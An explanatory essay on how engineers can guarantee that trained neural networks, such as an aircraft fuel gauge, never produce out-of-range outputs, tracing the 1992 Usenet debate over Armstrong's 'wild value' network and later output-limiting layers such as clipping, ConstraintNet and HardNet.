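# Guaranteeing that a trained neural network never produces out-of-range outputs: built-in knowledge, exhaustive testing and analysis of the weights

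## What is an out-of-range output, and what would a guarantee have to cover?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A procedure called training changes these numbers step by step until the function's outputs are close to those in a set of examples. Engineers use a network when they have many examples of a relation but no convenient formula for it. They have proposed using networks for some tasks where a bad output could kill people, such as estimating how much fuel an aircraft has left or choosing which way it should turn to avoid another aircraft.

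Training examples rarely cover every case. A network can match all of them and still give a physically impossible output, such as a negative quantity of fuel, for an untested input. In 1992, members of the Usenet discussion group comp.ai.neural-nets argued about whether anyone could rule such outputs out. Much of the argument was about an example in William Armstrong's *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation* (1992), a tiny network whose output stays within 0.002 of zero when the input is a whole number but drops to almost −40 when the input is one half. Armstrong, a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta, called such outputs "wild" values.

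### A trained network is a fixed function

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of simple operations that together turn a list of n real numbers into a list of m real numbers. Between input and output, the numbers pass through one or more layers of hidden units. The networks considered here are all feedforward, so the numbers move in one direction and the output depends only on the current input.

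Each hidden unit does two small calculations. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products, together with a constant that engineers call the bias. Then it puts the sum through an activation function, which bends the straight-line relation between input and output; without that bend, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Two activation functions matter for what follows:

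- The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), climbs smoothly from 0 towards 1 and never leaves that interval.
- The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is max(0, z). It turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones through unchanged, so it has no upper limit.

Albarghouthi's smallest example is the network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), which has a weight of 2, a bias of 1 and a ReLU. It outputs 7 for an input of 3 and 0 for an input of −4.

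A network with one hidden layer and one output is already large enough for many engineering jobs. Zakrzewski, in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent on aircraft software, writes it out in full:

f(x) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · γ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

Here the xⱼ are the n inputs, γ is the activation function, the wᵢⱼ and bᵢ are the weights and biases of the p hidden units, and the wᵢ and w₀ are the output weights and bias. The network has np + 2p + 1 adjustable numbers, or 141 with five inputs and twenty hidden units.

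Training sets the network's weights. The usual procedure takes inputs with known correct outputs, adds up the squared differences between the network's outputs and the correct ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that total. Two training runs may end with different weights, which has given networks a reputation for being unpredictable. Zakrzewski thinks this reputation comes from confusing the training process with the trained network. The result of training is hard to foresee, but once the weights are fixed, the same input always gives the same output, and an analyst can study the resulting function without knowing how it was trained.

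The exception is a network that keeps training while in use. Its weights change, so the same input may later give a different output, and a proof about the current weights does not apply to the new ones.

Zakrzewski concludes that certifying a trained network should be no harder than certifying a look-up table, the older way to store a complicated function in aircraft software. That seems a little too optimistic, because a table's output limits are easier to find. Software that interpolates between the entries of a table never goes above the highest entry or below the lowest, so an inspector can read the limits off the stored numbers. The network's 141 weights are also fixed and open to inspection, but finding the highest possible output takes more work than reading them.

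### What "out of range" can mean

Whether an output is out of range depends on the limits somebody has set, and these can be set in several ways. An aircraft fuel gauge shows the differences. Aircraft often carry fuel in the wings, where it is difficult to measure accurately in flight, as Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*. In Zakrzewski's version of the problem, the network receives sensor readings (pressure, temperature, acceleration, the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse) and outputs the mass of fuel. Suppose the tank holds 5,000 kg.

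The simplest specification is a fixed range, one pair of limits that applies to every input. For example, the gauge must never show less than 0 kg or more than 5,000 kg. Anyone who knows the size of the tank can set these limits, but the specification is weak. A network that always outputs 2,500 kg satisfies it and is useless as a gauge.

The limits of an input-dependent range change with the input. When an aircraft's fuel probe reads dry, the tank must be nearly empty if the aircraft is level. But if the wing has dipped, some fuel may have pooled in a corner the probe cannot reach, so the true amount could be anywhere from zero to that corner's capacity, perhaps 300 kg. A displayed value of 4,000 kg would then be impossible, even though it is well inside the fixed range.

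The most demanding specification is a tolerance around the target function, the function that training tries to approximate. For the gauge, the target is the true quantity of fuel, and the specification might require the display to stay within 50 kg of it. If the tilted tank holds 40 kg, a display of 250 kg meets both looser specifications but not this one. Strictly speaking, a tolerance is also an input-dependent range, since its limits move with the target, but writing one requires far more knowledge. The fixed range is still needed, because a display of −30 kg for an empty tank is within the 50 kg tolerance but below zero.

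Other applications also have limits that are either fixed or dependent on the input. Albarghouthi discusses a collision-avoidance network for aircraft that scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. When the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and flying far more slowly, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This limit is fixed but applies only to those inputs. He also describes a network that predicts the next position of a swinging pendulum. A pendulum left alone does not gain energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the present one, and the limit changes with the input.

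Much of the Usenet quarrel came from unstated limits. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University, whose message Armstrong quotes in a later post under the same title (1992), worked out that Armstrong wanted outputs to stay within, or not far beyond, the span of the outputs in the training set. Armstrong agreed. But Fahlman cautioned that a large, smooth excursion is sometimes the right answer, as when a sharper turn would snap off an aircraft's wings. He had a point, because a range taken from the training outputs is only as good as the data, unlike one set by a physical limit such as a tank's capacity.

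For some tasks, nobody can write the strictest kind of limit. Albarghouthi observes that correctly recognising a cat in a picture has no mathematical definition, so there is no target function to set a tolerance around. People can still state some properties that any acceptable output must have. Albarghouthi and some other verification researchers consider stating these properties harder than proving that a network satisfies them.

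### The inputs that a guarantee has to cover

A claim about every input must specify what the inputs are. Robert Lambert, who worked on computer vision at the University of Strathclyde, objected to Armstrong that calling a network fully reliable would require knowing its entire input set, and that a look-up table would then do the job more easily. In *Re: Correctness of NNs*, Armstrong (1992) agreed that the engineer has to specify the inputs, but replied that a superset is enough, which contains every input the network could receive and perhaps many that it never will.

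This set is the input domain. It is usually a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each input and contains every combination of values within those limits. In Zakrzewski's patent, the domain is such a box, and the software replaces any reading outside it with a nearby value inside it before the network runs.

A guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside its domain, and there is little reason for optimism about the network's outputs there. Choy (1993), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, asked how anyone could be sure that a network trained on the cosine between −π and π would follow the cosine elsewhere. Armstrong answered that one could be fairly sure it would not. He was hardly more confident about inputs between the training points, because training accounts only for the error at those points.

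The fuel gauge's inputs are sensor readings, and most combinations of readings could never occur together in a real tank. So Zakrzewski defines the box by the physical state of the tank instead (two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, its temperature, the acceleration) and uses a computer model to work out which readings each state would produce. Sensor noise then needs its own limits. Sidrane and colleagues treat the noise as random and show how this limits the guarantee. If a system has two independent sensors with normally distributed noise, and the analysis covers noise up to three standard deviations on each, the guarantee holds with certainty in 99.46% of cases and does not cover the remaining 0.54%.

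### The guarantee itself

Write D for the input domain, f for the trained network, and L(x) and U(x) for the lowest and highest acceptable output at input x. The guarantee is a proof that

L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every x in D.

For the gauge, x is the state of the tank, f(x) is the resulting display, and g(x) is the actual amount of fuel. All three specifications fit the same formula.

| Specification | L(x) | U(x) |
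|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Input-dependent range | least fuel possible at this attitude and probe reading | most fuel possible at this attitude and probe reading |
| Tolerance around the target function | g(x) − 50 kg | g(x) + 50 kg |

The statement must hold for every x, so a single input that breaks either inequality, called a counterexample, makes it false, however rare that input may be. A proof does not require finding the exact set of outputs. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define the interval property of a network as a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce from a given region of inputs, and possibly others. If this whole set lies within the limits, so do the real outputs.

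Sidrane and colleagues give an example of a tolerance for a network that estimates a robot's position in a room from noisy measurements of its distance to two beacons. They proved that, with noise of up to three standard deviations, the estimate is never wrong by more than 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 feet in the other, wherever the robot stands in its permitted area.

Most reports on a network's quality instead give an average error over a test set. Suppose engineers try the gauge on 10,000 inputs, and it is 10 kg out on 9,999 of them and 4,000 kg out on the last. The average error is 10.4 kg, which looks excellent. If the test set leaves out the bad input, the average is 10 kg and the failure goes unnoticed. Armstrong used a simple example to show that passing a set of tests can never be enough by itself. A system that is just a table of the correct outputs for the test cases would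 pass every test but be useless for any other input.

A measured failure rate comes closer to what a safety engineer wants, but very low rates take a long time to establish. Sidrane and colleagues cite an argument by Koopman and Wagner that showing a rate of one failure per billion hours, roughly the standard in aviation, takes at least a billion hours of testing, or more than 100,000 years. Fast software can be tested on billions of simulated cases, so showing such a rate is less impractical for a fuel gauge than for a car on a road. However, the simulated cases must come from the same distribution as the inputs in real use, and even a slight mismatch leaves the claimed rate unsupported. A guarantee over the whole domain does not depend on how often each input occurs.

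### Three ways to get one

Every method requires someone to know L and U. DeMers (1992), a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made this point against Armstrong in *Re: Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*. He held that no one can guarantee a safe result without some knowledge of the true function, and added, "If that's known, then why not build it in?"

His question describes the design-time approach. Before training, the engineer chooses an architecture in which no setting of the weights can give an out-of-range output. To do this, the engineer must know something about the target function, such as its limits or that it is monotonic. For example, a greater fuel height at a given attitude always means more fuel. Armstrong favoured monotonicity because a function that only rises between two tested points cannot go above the higher value or below the lower one.

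Exhaustive testing means running the trained network on every input in the domain and checking each output against the limits. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the weights, but does need a complete list of inputs that is short enough to test. Digital sensors produce a finite number of readings, but five sensors with 1,000 possible readings each have 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take about 32 years to test at a million per second.

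Weight analysis also comes after training, but it uses the network's formula instead of a list of inputs. An analyst uses the weights, biases and activation function to calculate how high and how low the output can go anywhere in the box. In *Re: Characterizing learnable functions* (August 1992), Armstrong expected such a calculation to be so pessimistic that the bound would be "uselessly large". Zakrzewski later combined weight analysis with testing, running the network on a grid of points and using the weights to limit how far the output could move between them. To prove that the output stays within a tolerance of the target function, the analyst also needs a version of that function that a computer can evaluate. For a fuel tank, that means trusting a model of the tank.

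## Why can a network that passes every test still produce a wild value?

Armstrong's tiny network has one input x, two sigmoid hidden units and one output, so it has only seven adjustable numbers. Armstrong (1992), in *Reducing Training time vs Generalisation*, gave weights that amount to this formula, where σ is the sigmoid:

f(x) = 40 · σ(10 − 40x) + 40 · σ(40x − 30) − 40

The two σ terms are the outputs of the two hidden units. The first is close to 1 for inputs below 1/4 and close to 0 for inputs above it. The second is close to 0 below 3/4 and close to 1 above it. For inputs below 1/4 or above 3/4, exactly one unit is close to 1, so the formula gives about 40 − 40 and the output is near zero. Between 1/4 and 3/4, both units are close to 0, so nothing cancels the final −40 and the output is about −40.

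| x | First unit | Second unit | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.00000 | −0.0018 |
| 0.1 | 0.99753 | 0.00000 | −0.099 |
| 0.25 | 0.50000 | 0.00000 | −20.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | −39.996 |
| 0.75 | 0.00000 | 0.50000 | −20.0 |
| 1 | 0.00000 | 0.99995 | −0.0018 |

At x = 0 the first unit gives 1/(1 + e^(−10)), which falls short of 1 by 0.0000454, and 40 times that shortfall is 0.0018. At x = 1 the second unit falls short by the same amount. At every other whole number the output is far closer to zero (about −8 × 10⁻²¹ at x = 2), so the deviation at whole numbers never exceeds about 0.0018. The output at one half is e¹⁰ − 1, or about 22,000, times as large.

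Armstrong required the output to stay within 0.002 of zero between 0 and 1. The network breaks this limit from x = 0.0024 to x = 0.9976, so a single test at 0.1 or 0.7 would have exposed the error. A finer grid of tests solves the problem with one input, as Armstrong said, but usually not with ten. He feared that many networks already in use contained a "neural net virus", a small subnetwork of this kind that changed their outputs only in one small region.

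### Would training ever arrive at this network?

Armstrong chose his network's weights himself instead of training it, then defined the correct output at each whole number as whatever his formula gives there. The training error is therefore exactly zero, so gradient descent, the usual training procedure, does not change the weights.

DeMers replied within hours that the example was "completely absurd" and asked how training could have produced those weights. Training normally starts from small random weights, which keep each sigmoid near its middle, where the curve is almost straight, so the whole network starts out almost linear. From that start, with whole-number inputs and correct outputs that are all tiny, he could see no way for gradient descent to produce a dip 40 deep, and he challenged Armstrong to show him one.

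The arithmetic supports DeMers, because a network that outputs zero for every input has a total squared error of only 0.0000066 over all the whole numbers. Once training gets near that flat solution, almost no error remains to move the weights, and certainly not enough to move them from near zero up to 40. DeMers was asking how training would reach Armstrong's network, but Armstrong had shown that training would not leave it. Armstrong did not return to the question of starting weights in his replies to Fahlman over the next two days.

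His more general reason for distrusting sigmoid networks was that every weight affects every output, and some weights are positive and others negative. He thought this left very little hope of controlling the values between the tested points. DeMers answered that most of the weights in practical networks, such as those that read handwritten digits, matter very little.

Armstrong and DeMers had been arguing about why a network should give sensible outputs at untrained inputs. Armstrong pointed out that continuity can't be the reason, because a continuous function can oscillate arbitrarily fast between the data points. DeMers agreed that data alone can't determine the function, and he counted how many functions would fit. With k yes/no inputs there are 2^k possible cases, and if the examples fix a yes/no output for N of them, 2^(2^k − N) different functions fit the examples perfectly. With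 ten inputs and examples that cover 1,000 of the 1,024 cases, almost 17 million functions still fit.

So something besides the data must determine which function the network learns. DeMers thought that for neural networks this was smoothness. A network with random weights usually varies gently, and training bends it to follow the data. This describes how training tends to go, and DeMers presented his conclusion about wild values as a belief, so it doesn't prove anything about a particular network. His advice to build in a known bound is sounder. Warren Sarle of SAS Institute later made the same general point in the newsgroup's FAQ, writing that generalisation requires prior knowledge.

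### Training sets that force a peak

Fahlman (1992) joined the thread the next day and described a kind of training set that leads to an excursion, which Armstrong's example had lacked. In Fahlman's first sketch, two neighbouring raised points interrupt a long row of points at zero. After long training on this set, the output of a network with two hidden units may pass through every point and still rise far above the two raised points in the gap between them. The output may instead form a flat plateau between them, which Fahlman considered more likely with ordinary training.

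In his second sketch, a two-unit network has no such choice. The points now climb in two steps on the left of the gap and come down in two steps on the right. Armstrong's network, turned upside down so that the pit becomes a peak, shows why. Its outputs at 0, 0.05 and 0.1 are 0.0018, 0.0134 and 0.0989, and the same values appear in reverse order at 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Each value on the left is about 7.4 times the one before, which is how a sigmoid rises in its lowest part, which Fahlman called the "ankle". To match all six points exactly, one sigmoid has to climb through the left group and the other has to come down through the right. The climbing sigmoid then continues to its full height, here 40, so the network's output peaks at about 400 times the highest training value.

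The height of the peak depends on very small differences in the data. Three equally spaced points on the ankle determine the sigmoid's full height, but only because the growth slows slightly, from a factor of 7.387 to 7.373. Rounding the three outputs to four significant digits changes the height of the fitted sigmoid from 40 to about 59. Armstrong wrote more generally that when small training values force a huge output, the result depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic, and that he had no idea whether lower precision would make the excursions larger or smaller.

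With more hidden units, the plateau becomes possible again. Fahlman described a network with four, in which two units raise the output to the plateau in two steps and the other two bring it down. Armstrong had asked whether this flat solution was only a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve although a better set exists elsewhere. Fahlman said it was not, because its error is also zero, or as close to zero as one likes if the steps are steep enough. Armstrong answered that one could choose the values along the flat stretches so that only the peaked solution fits them perfectly. He was probably right, but the values would have to be exact to many decimal places, and real measurements are far too noisy for that.

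A peak and a plateau that both pass through every training point have the same training error. Which one training produces depends on the number of hidden units, the starting weights and any other terms the engineer adds to the error.

Fahlman pointed out that polynomials often swing in the same way. The cubic curve through the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 1) is x(x − 1)(7 − 2x)/6. It is smooth, yet it gives −0.25 at x = 0.5 and 1.25 at x = 2.5. Armstrong liked the comparison but guessed that polynomials would be far worse than networks, because a sigmoid levels off and a polynomial goes to infinity.

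### Fahlman's four remedies

Armstrong accepted Fahlman's point that some excursions are correct, but said that the engineer should then add training and test points where they occur. He was worried about excursions that nobody knew about, in input spaces too large to test. Fahlman proposed four remedies for engineers who do want to keep the output within the range of the training outputs.

The first is weight decay, which adds to the training error a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. Training then produces smaller weights and a slightly worse fit. This works extremely well against Armstrong's original network. The squares of its seven numbers add up to 9,000, so even a penalty of one billionth per unit comes to 0.000009, which is more than the flat network's entire error.

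Armstrong objected that enough training points in the right places would overwhelm the penalty. That is true, but at a more usual penalty of 0.0001 per unit, the flat network would still score better until the points at 0 and 1 each appeared in the training set more than 130,000 times. His stronger objection is that an engineer can raise the penalty to match the number of points, but doing so will also flatten real peaks in regions with few examples.

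Clipping, the second remedy, replaces any output beyond the limits with the nearest permitted value. Fahlman called it trivial, and Armstrong agreed, but said that unwanted excursions inside the limits would remain. He believed that finding them was NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method is fast on every large case. This puzzled Fahlman, because clipping doesn't require finding excursions. The two had different specifications in mind. Clipping enforces a fixed range, while Armstrong wanted to allow some excursions and forbid others, which requires a range that depends on the input. Fahlman replied that somebody had better tell the network's designer which excursions are acceptable.

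A third possibility is to build the function from local pieces, such as splines, which are short polynomial curves joined smoothly. They can fit the training points exactly without wild swings, but they are poor at capturing patterns that span the whole data set. Armstrong agreed that this was a weakness, and hoped to recover some of those patterns by forcing the function to be monotonic where the engineer knows it should be.

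Finally, Fahlman suggested using more hidden units than the data require and adding terms to the training error that favour well-behaved solutions. Armstrong expected the opposite effect, warning that with many layers the nearly straight parts of the sigmoids could line up and produce a big excursion even if every weight was fairly small. Fahlman replied that nothing in training would line them up unless the data in some sense forced it, and that weight decay would remove whatever did not help the fit.

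Weight decay and extra error terms can make wild values less likely, but neither guarantees that a particular trained network will never produce one. Clipping does guarantee that outputs stay in range, but only for a fixed range.

### Data, weights or design

Armstrong briefly discussed all three strategies a few days before he posted his network, the closest the debate came to comparing them. He started with test data and a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. If the tests are far apart, K has to be tiny for them to put a useful limit on the output in between. For his network, even if every whole-number test gave exactly zero, guaranteeing an output within 0.002 of zero halfway between two tests would require a K of at most 0.004, but the network's steepest slope is about 400.

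He was also pessimistic about calculating K from the weights, and the only alternative he could see was to force the function to be monotonic within each part of the input space. He ended by asking whether anyone knew another straightforward way to bound the values between test points. Platt (1992), in *Interpolation and neural networks*, replied the next day that it was quite straightforward, and listed "partition of unity" among his keywords. In the usual form of that technique, the output is a weighted average of stored values, so it always stays between the lowest and highest of them.

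In the 1993 thread that Choy started about whether networks can extrapolate, Armstrong wrote that small weights or a separate test set might prevent some wild deviations. But with many inputs, nobody can collect enough points to be sure of the function everywhere, and certainty requires a design technique that does not depend on "the luck of the draw". Nobody in the thread proposed analysing the trained weights.

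One exchange in it illustrates DeMers's advice. Louis Denger objected that any secondary-school student knows the cosine repeats, so a properly instructed network could continue the curve. Sarle replied that the only way he knew to do this was to give the network a periodic activation function, which was "really cheating" for anyone interested in extrapolation in general. But an engineer who knows that the target function is periodic can use that knowledge by choosing such an activation function.

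### What trained networks have done

One wild value in the debate came from real training, and it came from Armstrong's own program, atree, which trained adaptive logic networks (trees of logic gates such as AND and OR). In *Neural Nets and Brains*, Armstrong (1992) quotes a message from Mike Black, who trained atree on the one and two times tables with 1 × 6 left out. The program then gave about 35 for 1 × 6, while a sigmoid network that Black trained gave a value between 5 and 7.

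Armstrong suspected the way atree encoded numbers as patterns of bits. Even with a better encoding, he said, a logic network would tend to repeat the answer for a neighbouring input instead of interpolating. Holmen (1992), in *Neural Nets and Brains*, then trained atree on the times tables and got the answer for 1 × 7, which fits Armstrong's description.

These few informal runs don't show how often wild values occur. Still, Black's result shows that they can occur without hand-chosen weights, and his sigmoid network behaved as DeMers would have predicted. Armstrong had written the same day that both kinds of network could give unexpected values that testing misses, and he never claimed that logic networks were safe as they stood.

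Smaller violations are much easier to produce. The simplest possible fuel gauge is a network with no hidden units, whose output is a weight times one sensor reading plus a bias. If it is trained on readings of 0, 1, 2 and 3, with 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 kg of fuel respectively, the line 300x − 200 gives the smallest total squared error, so the gauge shows −200 kg when the reading is 0. Gradient descent with small enough steps ends at this line from any starting weights, because the error has only one lowest point. A test would catch this fault, and hidden units would improve the fit. But squared error penalizes a display of −10 kg for an empty tank no more than one of +10 kg, so a gauge with an unrestricted output may still dip below zero at some nearly empty states, including untested ones. DeMers's objection to the 40-deep pit does not apply to these small dips, which still break the fixed range.

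Some members of the group doubted that a guarantee was a sensible goal. Lambert (1992), in *Correctness of NNs*, maintained that networks for real-world tasks can never be completely reliable, and wanted them to recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to classify them. He also asked whether people would accept networks as car drivers if they reduced deaths without eliminating them. Holmen's customers, however, worried that networks were "black boxes" and were not reassured to hear that one had worked last time.

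Later work on image classifiers gives another reason to doubt that ordinary training always produces a smooth function. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly changed the output of classifiers with excellent test results by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They call such a picture an adversarial example. This evidence against DeMers's view is strongest for networks with thousands of inputs, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

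Adversarial examples are much weaker evidence about out-of-range outputs. A classifier that labels a bus as an ostrich is wrong, but "ostrich" is a permitted label, and its score normally still lies between 0 and 1. Researchers also find most of these pictures by deliberate search, so their success rate does not show how often such inputs would turn up in normal use. Engineers can apply the same kind of search to a fuel gauge by looking for the input that produces the highest displayed value. Any value above 5,000 kg is a counterexample, but the search may miss inputs that produce one.

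## Does limiting the output layer settle the matter?

The simplest design-time approach uses only the permitted range. The engineer leaves the network as it is and adds one last step, which turns whatever number it produces into a number between the limits. Call the raw output z and the limits L and U. The clip that Fahlman suggested returns

clip(z) = min(U, max(L, z)),

and a scaled sigmoid returns

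L + (U − L) · σ(z).

The clip returns the smaller of U and max(L, z), so its output can't be above U. Both of those numbers are at least L, so the output can't be below L either. The sigmoid formula adds a fraction of the distance U − L to L, because σ(z) lies between 0 and 1, so its output also stays within the range. Neither proof depends on the weights, the number of hidden units or the number of inputs. The guarantee is therefore the same for a gauge with five sensors or five thousand, and it still holds after retraining. Both proofs assume that z is a real number, but software can also produce invalid values, which some ways of writing a clip let through.

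The two formulas differ at the ends of the range. A clip can return exactly 0 kg, but a sigmoid scaled to 0–5,000 kg returns 10 kg only when z is about −6.2, and it cannot return 0 for any finite z.

Many networks already have a limit of this kind. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that a ReLU at the output keeps it from going below zero. Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns its inputs into positive numbers that add up to 1.

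### Clipping never increases the error

Suppose the correct value t lies between L and U. If z is also in range, clipping doesn't change it. If z is above U, then t ≤ U < z, so clipping reduces the error from z − t to U − t. The same argument applies when z is below L, so clipping improves every out-of-range output.

The simple fuel gauge with the formula 300x − 200 shows −200, 100, 400 and 700 kg at its four readings, where the correct values are 0, 0, 0 and 1,000 kg. Clipping the output at zero corrects the first value and lowers the total squared error from 300,000 to 260,000. The 400 kg error at the third reading remains, because 400 kg is a permitted value.

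The proof fails if the target can fall outside the range. For example, cold, dense fuel might let a crew load 5,100 kg into a tank that the engineer rated at 5,000 kg. A raw output of 5,090 kg would then have an error of 10 kg, and clipping it to 5,000 kg would increase the error to 100 kg.

When a network has several outputs, the permitted combinations form a region C, and the counterpart of a clip is projection, which replaces the raw output z with the nearest point p in C. The result carries over if C is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Min and Azizan prove this with the triangle formed by z, p and the target t. The angle at p can't be less than 90°. If it were, a small step from p towards t would stay inside C and end closer to z, although p is already the closest point. The side opposite such an angle is the longest, so t is at least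 as far from z as from p. In symbols, (z − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0, and therefore

|z − t|² = |z − p|² + |p − t|² − 2(z − p)·(t − p) ≥ |z − p|² + |p − t|².

The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance that the projection moved the output.

Convexity matters even with one output. If the permitted values are 0 to 1 and 3 to 4, the nearest one to a raw output of 2.1 is 3. If the target is 1, moving the output to 3 raises the error from 1.1 to 2.

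"Error" here means straight-line distance, but the largest error in any single output can still grow. Suppose the second output must always be half the first, and the correct outputs are (0, 0). Projection moves a raw output of (1, 1) to (1.2, 0.6). The distance falls from 1.41 to 1.34, but the largest single error rises from 1 to 1.2. Clipping to a box avoids this problem because it treats each output separately.

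This caveat affects an argument by Fabiani and Goulart (2022) in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*. They train networks to imitate slower conventional controllers and prove that the controlled system behaves well if the network's worst-case error is small enough. To keep the commands within the permitted set, they suggest projecting the trained network's output, and they argue that the worst-case bound still holds. But they measure the error by its largest component or by the sum of its components, and projection can increase either. Their conclusion holds for box limits and for controllers with a single output, which includes all their numerical examples.

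### What a fixed range lets through

Clipping the output to ±0.002 repairs Armstrong's network completely, even if nobody knows where the raw output goes out of range. At x = 1/2, the clip changes the output from −39.996 to −0.002, and it leaves the outputs at whole numbers unchanged.

Suppose the target does drop to −40 elsewhere, say between x = 5 and x = 6. The clip must then allow −40, so the −39.996 at x = 1/2 passes unchanged, which was Armstrong's objection to clipping.

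He also sketched why wild values are hard to find. Networks of logic gates are a special case of multilayer networks, and deciding whether such a network ever outputs a 1 is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. An unexpected 1 is about the simplest possible wild value, so a fast general method for finding wild values would also solve satisfiability.

The sketch is plausible, but an engineer who can write the limits as functions of the input, L(x) and U(x), doesn't need to search. The software computes both limits for the current input and clips the output to them. In this example, the limits are ±0.002 for inputs between 0 and 1, and the lower limit reaches −40 for inputs between 5 and 6.

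For the fuel gauge with a dry probe and a dipped wing, the limits are 0 and 300 kg, so clipping turns a raw output of 4,000 kg into 300 kg. If the tank holds 40 kg, the display is still 260 kg too high, far outside the 50 kg tolerance. Clipping to within the tolerance would require the true quantity, which the software could then display directly.

### Building moving limits into the network

Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, describe a network called ConstraintNet, which three of the four authors worked on at the car maker Porsche. Its final layer has no trainable weights. The layer receives the corners v₁, …, v_M of the region permitted for the current input, along with M raw numbers from the layer before, and returns a weighted average of the corners:

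output = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(z) · vᵢ

The softmax weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average always lies inside the region, whatever the earlier layers compute. With a single output, the region is an interval with corners L and U, and the formula becomes L + (U − L) · σ(z₂ − z₁), a scaled sigmoid with moving limits. Like any sigmoid, it can approach L and U but not reach them.

The earlier layers also need the limits as an input. Without them, those layers would produce the same raw numbers for a photograph whatever the limits were, so changing the limits would change the output, even if the right answer lay within both the old and new limits. During training, Brosowsky and colleagues draw new valid limits each time an example is used, so that the network learns to give the same answer under all of them.

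Their first application locates the eyes and nose in a photograph. All three points must lie in a box around the face, with the eyes above the nose and the left eye to the left of the right one. The six coordinates split into three groups, which are confined to an interval, a triangle and a pyramid with five corners. The final layer therefore needs only ten raw numbers, one for each corner. Splitting the outputs saves a lot of work, because a box for 20 outputs has over a million corners, while 20 separate intervals have only 40 endpoints.

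The second application is cruise control, where the network chooses the acceleration of a car following another vehicle. The upper limit is the highest acceleration from which the car can still brake smoothly without getting too close, assuming the vehicle ahead keeps its current acceleration. If that vehicle suddenly brakes harder, the network's output still falls within limits that are now wrong. The 2020 paper gives no measurements for either application, so it establishes the guarantee without showing how accurate the network is.

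Min and Azizan, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalise the clip instead. Their layer handles limits on weighted sums of the outputs, written b_L(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b_U(x), where each row of the matrix A holds the weights of one sum. It returns

y = f + A⁺[ReLU(b_L − Af) − ReLU(Af − b_U)].

Here f is the raw output, and each ReLU measures how far a sum lies beyond its limit. A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts the required changes in the sums into changes in the outputs. With one output and A = 1, the layer is an ordinary clip. In the paper's smallest example, the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a raw output of (3, 5) breaks the limit by 2, and the layer moves it to (4, 4).

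The formula works only if, for every input, at least one possible output satisfies all the limits. It also can't limit more sums than there are outputs, so a gauge for two wing tanks could limit the reading for each tank but not the total as well.

The layer also doesn't always choose the nearest permitted point, so it can increase the error. Suppose the first output must not exceed 0 and the sum of the two outputs must not exceed 1. If the raw output is (1, 0) and the correct one is (0, −1), the layer keeps the sum at 1 and returns (0, 1), which raises the error from 1.41 to 2. Projection would return (0, 0) and lower the error to 1. However, Min and Azizan prove that, under mild conditions, the error grows by at most a constant factor. A large enough network with this layer can therefore still approximate any permitted target as closely as desired.

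*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) uses the true projection onto a convex region that may change with the input. There is no general formula for this projection, so the layer splits the region's definition into two simpler sets, often a flat surface and a box, and alternates between them repeatedly. It would reach the exact projection with unlimited steps, but in practice it stops after a fixed number. The result satisfies any equations among the constraints, apart from rounding, but may break an inequality slightly.

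Unlike a clipped network, a Pinet network therefore satisfies its inequalities only to within a tolerance. An engineer can compensate by tightening the limits, but a guarantee also requires proof that the violation stays smaller than this margin for every input. *HardNet++* (2026) extends hard limits to nonlinear constraints, also by repeated projection. Its convergence proof depends on assumptions about the constraints and likewise shows only that the output approaches the permitted region.

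### Accuracy, violations and running time

Min and Azizan compared their layer with a plain network, a network trained with a penalty for violations, and DC3, an older method that corrects the output in repeated small steps. In one test, the networks had to learn a function between −2 and 2 while avoiding forbidden regions. All 50 training examples lay between −1.2 and 1.2. The results are averages over five runs, each with 401 test inputs.

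| Method | Mean squared error | Largest violation | Time for the test set | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.14 ms | 2.2 s |
| Penalty for violations | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.15 ms | 3.9 s |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 6.02 ms | 15.7 s |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.88 ms | 5.6 s |

The penalty made both the error and the violations worse, probably because it acts only at the training inputs. HardNet's error was low, but the test favoured it because 40% of the domain had no training examples, so the limits were the only information available there. The gain should be smaller where data are plentiful.

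A second test, steering a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, shows that the guarantee can worsen routes and slow computation. The plain network's routes had an average score of 422, where lower is better, but broke the safety limits badly. The penalty network and DC3 scored 480 with much smaller violations. HardNet had no violations and scored 519, about 8% above those two. A conventional safe controller also had no violations but scored 948. HardNet took 2.7 ms to run, compared with 0.23 ms for the plain network and 579 ms for the conventional controller.

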